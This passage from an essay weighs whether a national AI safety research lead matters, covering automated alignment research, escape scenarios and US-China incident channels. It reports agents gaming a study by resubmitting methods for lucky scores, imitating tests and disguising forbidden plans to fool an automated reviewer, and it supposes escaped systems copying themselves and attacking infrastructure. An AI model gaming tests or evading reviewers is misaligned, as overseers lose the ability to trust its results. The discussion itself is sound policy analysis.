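| Tenfold | 8 points | 24 points |
| Threefold | 17 points | 51 points |

(These figures assume that both countries' research falls within the range. The middle column uses the estimated American lead for 2024.)

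A small research lead could therefore be enough if both countries were already close to success. For example, if developers had a monitoring method that worked, needed only to make it more reliable, and could estimate the remaining work to within a factor of three, a country with 1.75 times its rival's research might succeed where the rival failed. Control of advanced AI doesn't seem to be at that stage. If it were, METR's reviewers would have judged Anthropic's safeguards more favorably.

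A lead would also matter more if control depended on discovering a single method. If every unit of research were equally likely to produce it, a country doing 1.75 times as much research as its only rival would find it first 64% of the time. That is a real advantage, especially if the country needed the method immediately. But a 36% chance of coming second is large, and whichever country came first would probably want the other to use the method too.

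The illustration overstates the leader's position in two ways. It assumes each country can use only its own research, but each can read most of what the other publishes. If that cut the effective lead to 1.1 to 1, the gain across the widest range would be 1 percentage point. The illustration also keeps the requirement fixed, but more capable models will presumably need more safety research. If the next generation needed ten times as much, each country's chance of having done enough would fall by 25 percentage points, about four times the gain from the full lead.

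People could reasonably disagree with the ten-thousand-fold range. Those who think today's methods nearly work would choose a narrower range near the bottom, while those who think control requires ideas nobody has had yet might doubt that more of the same research would ever be enough. But using a narrow range to argue that a small lead is decisive requires evidence for that range, which a count of papers can't provide.

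### When AI does the safety research

Until recently, a country that wanted much more safety research needed to train more researchers. AI agents may change this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), power-seeking and obedience to jailbreaks.

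Each team had five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They started from a survey of published methods, which other agents had prepared. An agent then proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

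The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average.

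The comparison favored the agent teams, as the paper acknowledges. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent team's winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The researchers may also have been less expert than the best people at frontier developers.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding chips, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so in this kind of work a country may not gain much from having more experienced people to direct them.

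In a test closer to what a developer would need, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered the same ten problems that the agent was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the model was almost as well aligned in general as the released one.

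If this approach works more widely, a country's safety research in 2027 could depend more on its computing power and the models it can use than on how many papers its professors have written. That might favour the United States more than paper counts do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory repeating the experiment would probably have to use a Chinese model.

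Models and chips can spread much faster than experienced researchers. A Chinese company with a good enough model of its own could start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, but training hundreds of alignment specialists would take it years. An American lead based on models might therefore last only until the next strong open-weight release.

Older papers would still be useful, though not mainly to the country where they were written. Chen and colleagues' agents closed 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when they had a survey of published methods, and 21% when they didn't. This comparison was run only once, on one problem, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, published research helps anyone who can afford the agents.

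### What the agents can't judge

The agents succeeded on problems that already had good tests. They could try many methods and keep whatever scored well, so they didn't need to pick out promising ideas in advance. Loss of control is harder to study this way because there may be no test for a new kind of failure, and a model with hidden aims may pass the existing tests.

Choosing what to work on requires more judgement, and AI has done much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2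 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

People's estimated agreement with the labels was only 77%, so the experts can be wrong, and a model could occasionally be right when it disagreed with them. But a government that wanted to rely on automated safety research would need some reason to think the model was right, and we can't yet check most of these judgements against what happened later.

Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. However, Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and more skilled cheating might have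 been harder to catch.

Automation could make the problem worse if it speeds up capability research more than safety research. This could happen because a capability experiment usually has a quick, clear score, while a dangerous tendency might appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues list this among their main concerns. A country with ten times as many chips would then produce more safety research but also more powerful models that needed it, and could end up further from controlling advanced AI than when it started.

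Experienced researchers are therefore still valuable for the hardest part of the work, deciding what would count as good evidence that a model is under control. The case for a national lead is stronger for this work than for research that agents can do overnight. But even a country whose researchers have excellent judgment can't make its rivals follow their advice.

### Harm from a rival's system

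If the leading country aligned its own models, that would not change the behaviour of a misaligned system built elsewhere. If such a system escaped from its developer, it could copy itself to computers in the leading country, steal money there, attack its power grid or help someone make a biological weapon.

A controlled AI at home could still help by finding and fixing weaknesses in the country's computers before a foreign system exploited them, or by detecting an intrusion sooner. Whether that would be enough depends partly on which system was more capable and partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. The country would need to protect every hospital and water company, including those that had never updated their software, while the foreign system might need only one way in.

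Some simple arithmetic shows how much the exposure could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the leading country has a 5% chance each year of a disastrous failure in its own systems, and its rival has a 10% chance. We treat the two risks as independent. The table gives the leading country's yearly chance of suffering a disaster from either source:

| | Every foreign failure reaches the leader | Half of foreign failures reach the leader |
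|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| The leader removes its own risk completely | 10% | 5% |
| The rival halves its risk | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Both of these happen | 5% | 2.5% |

If AI failures abroad always cross the border, the leading country gains slightly more from helping its rival halve the risk from the rival's systems than from making its own systems perfectly safe. If only half of those failures cross the border, the leader should prioritize its own systems. In both cases it does best by reducing both risks, but it can eliminate only the domestic risk on its own.

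### The case for relying on a lead anyway

Supporters of an American lead can accept all this and still prefer a lead to an agreement with China. Amodei made a version of this argument in a January essay, which Semafor summarised as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought export controls would help because he expected the critical period for building very powerful AI to come while China was still behind in making chips.

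Part of the argument is that a lead gives developers time for safety work, but a research lead alone gives them little time. If Chinese safety research kept growing at its estimated rate of about 36% a year and American output stood still, China would close a gap of 1.75 to 1 in yearly output in 22 months. It would close the estimated 2024 gap of 1.2 to 1 in seven months.

Supporters of a lead also distrust promises that nobody can check. If the United States slowed down and China secretly didn't, the United States could lose its lead and its influence over how everyone else builds AI. Officials can't tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a new frontier model or running an existing one for customers. Chinese companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, which is a fair reason for doubt.

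American promises aren't very reliable either. In a dispute Mowshowitz describes, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed out that the company's latest safety policy had dropped its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected to its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark better, but he defended the new policy as necessary flexibility and said a company trying to raise the industry's standards has far more influence at the frontier.

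Amodei has a point, because rivals are more likely to copy a successful company than a cautious one that fails. But every developer could make the same argument, including a Chinese company competing with the United States. If each one must stay ahead to make AI safe, none of them can slow down.

Racing may also increase the foreign risk that the leader can't control. In the table's terms, suppose the leader uses its lead to cut its own yearly risk from 5% to 2%, while the rival does less safety work to catch up and its risk rises from 10% to 15%. If every foreign failure reaches the leader, its total risk rises from 14.5% to 16.7%, even though its own systems are safer. Someone who expects the rival to race just as hard whatever the leader does would reject this example, and that disagreement probably matters more than the exact size of the lead.

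### The September proposal to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that careful work at the frontier was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was worried partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Progress would still seem fast under his proposal, and developers would have to make good use of the extra time.

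His motives are open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf didn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, which could mean that the danger is obvious to everyone in the industry, or that a slowdown would suit the leading companies.

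Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Safety research can improve the training and the tools for looking inside a model. But whether to hold a model back is a matter of law and management, so a country with excellent researchers can still get that decision wrong.

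Beijing rejected the September proposal. A country that is slightly behind would understandably dislike a plan to slow down, since it could stay behind permanently, especially when the plan comes from an American executive who also wants to restrict its supply of chips. This doesn't make the proposal a bad idea, but an equal slowdown may not look equal to both sides. A more attractive offer might include something China wants, and the United States would then have to decide how much it would concede for a safer rival.

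The US government was also reluctant to work jointly. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down such calls, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping a week earlier, and preferred a domestic agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord could make American models safer if the companies keep to it, but it places no obligations on Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

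### What the two governments have agreed

Even so, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety in Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that several former American officials argued in July that these talks would serve American security, because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to put to sceptics of cooperation, since it doesn't depend on trusting China or even on reaching an agreement.

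In September, negotiators discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive", but state media describe most talks this way unless someone walks out. By then, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

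The results were modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the two-day summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to communicate about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. (The two presidents also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.)

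As of 17 November, the US-China talks on AI had not yet taken place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a 23 November event on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward.

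Those details could decide whether the channel works. Suppose a model escapes from a company in Hangzhou on a Saturday night. Someone at the company has to notice, decide the incident is serious enough to report and persuade an official to tell the Americans, who may be the company's main competitors. The official then has to reach someone in Washington who understands the message and can warn the companies running the internet's main services. Waiting until Monday is the easiest choice at every step if the two governments haven't agreed what counts as serious.

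Still, a warning channel requires less trust than an agreement to slow down. The United States can't easily check a Chinese promise to train smaller models, but if China sends a description of an escaped system and the computers it has used, American engineers can immediately search their own networks for it. China would benefit from a prompt American warning in the same way, whichever country had published more papers.
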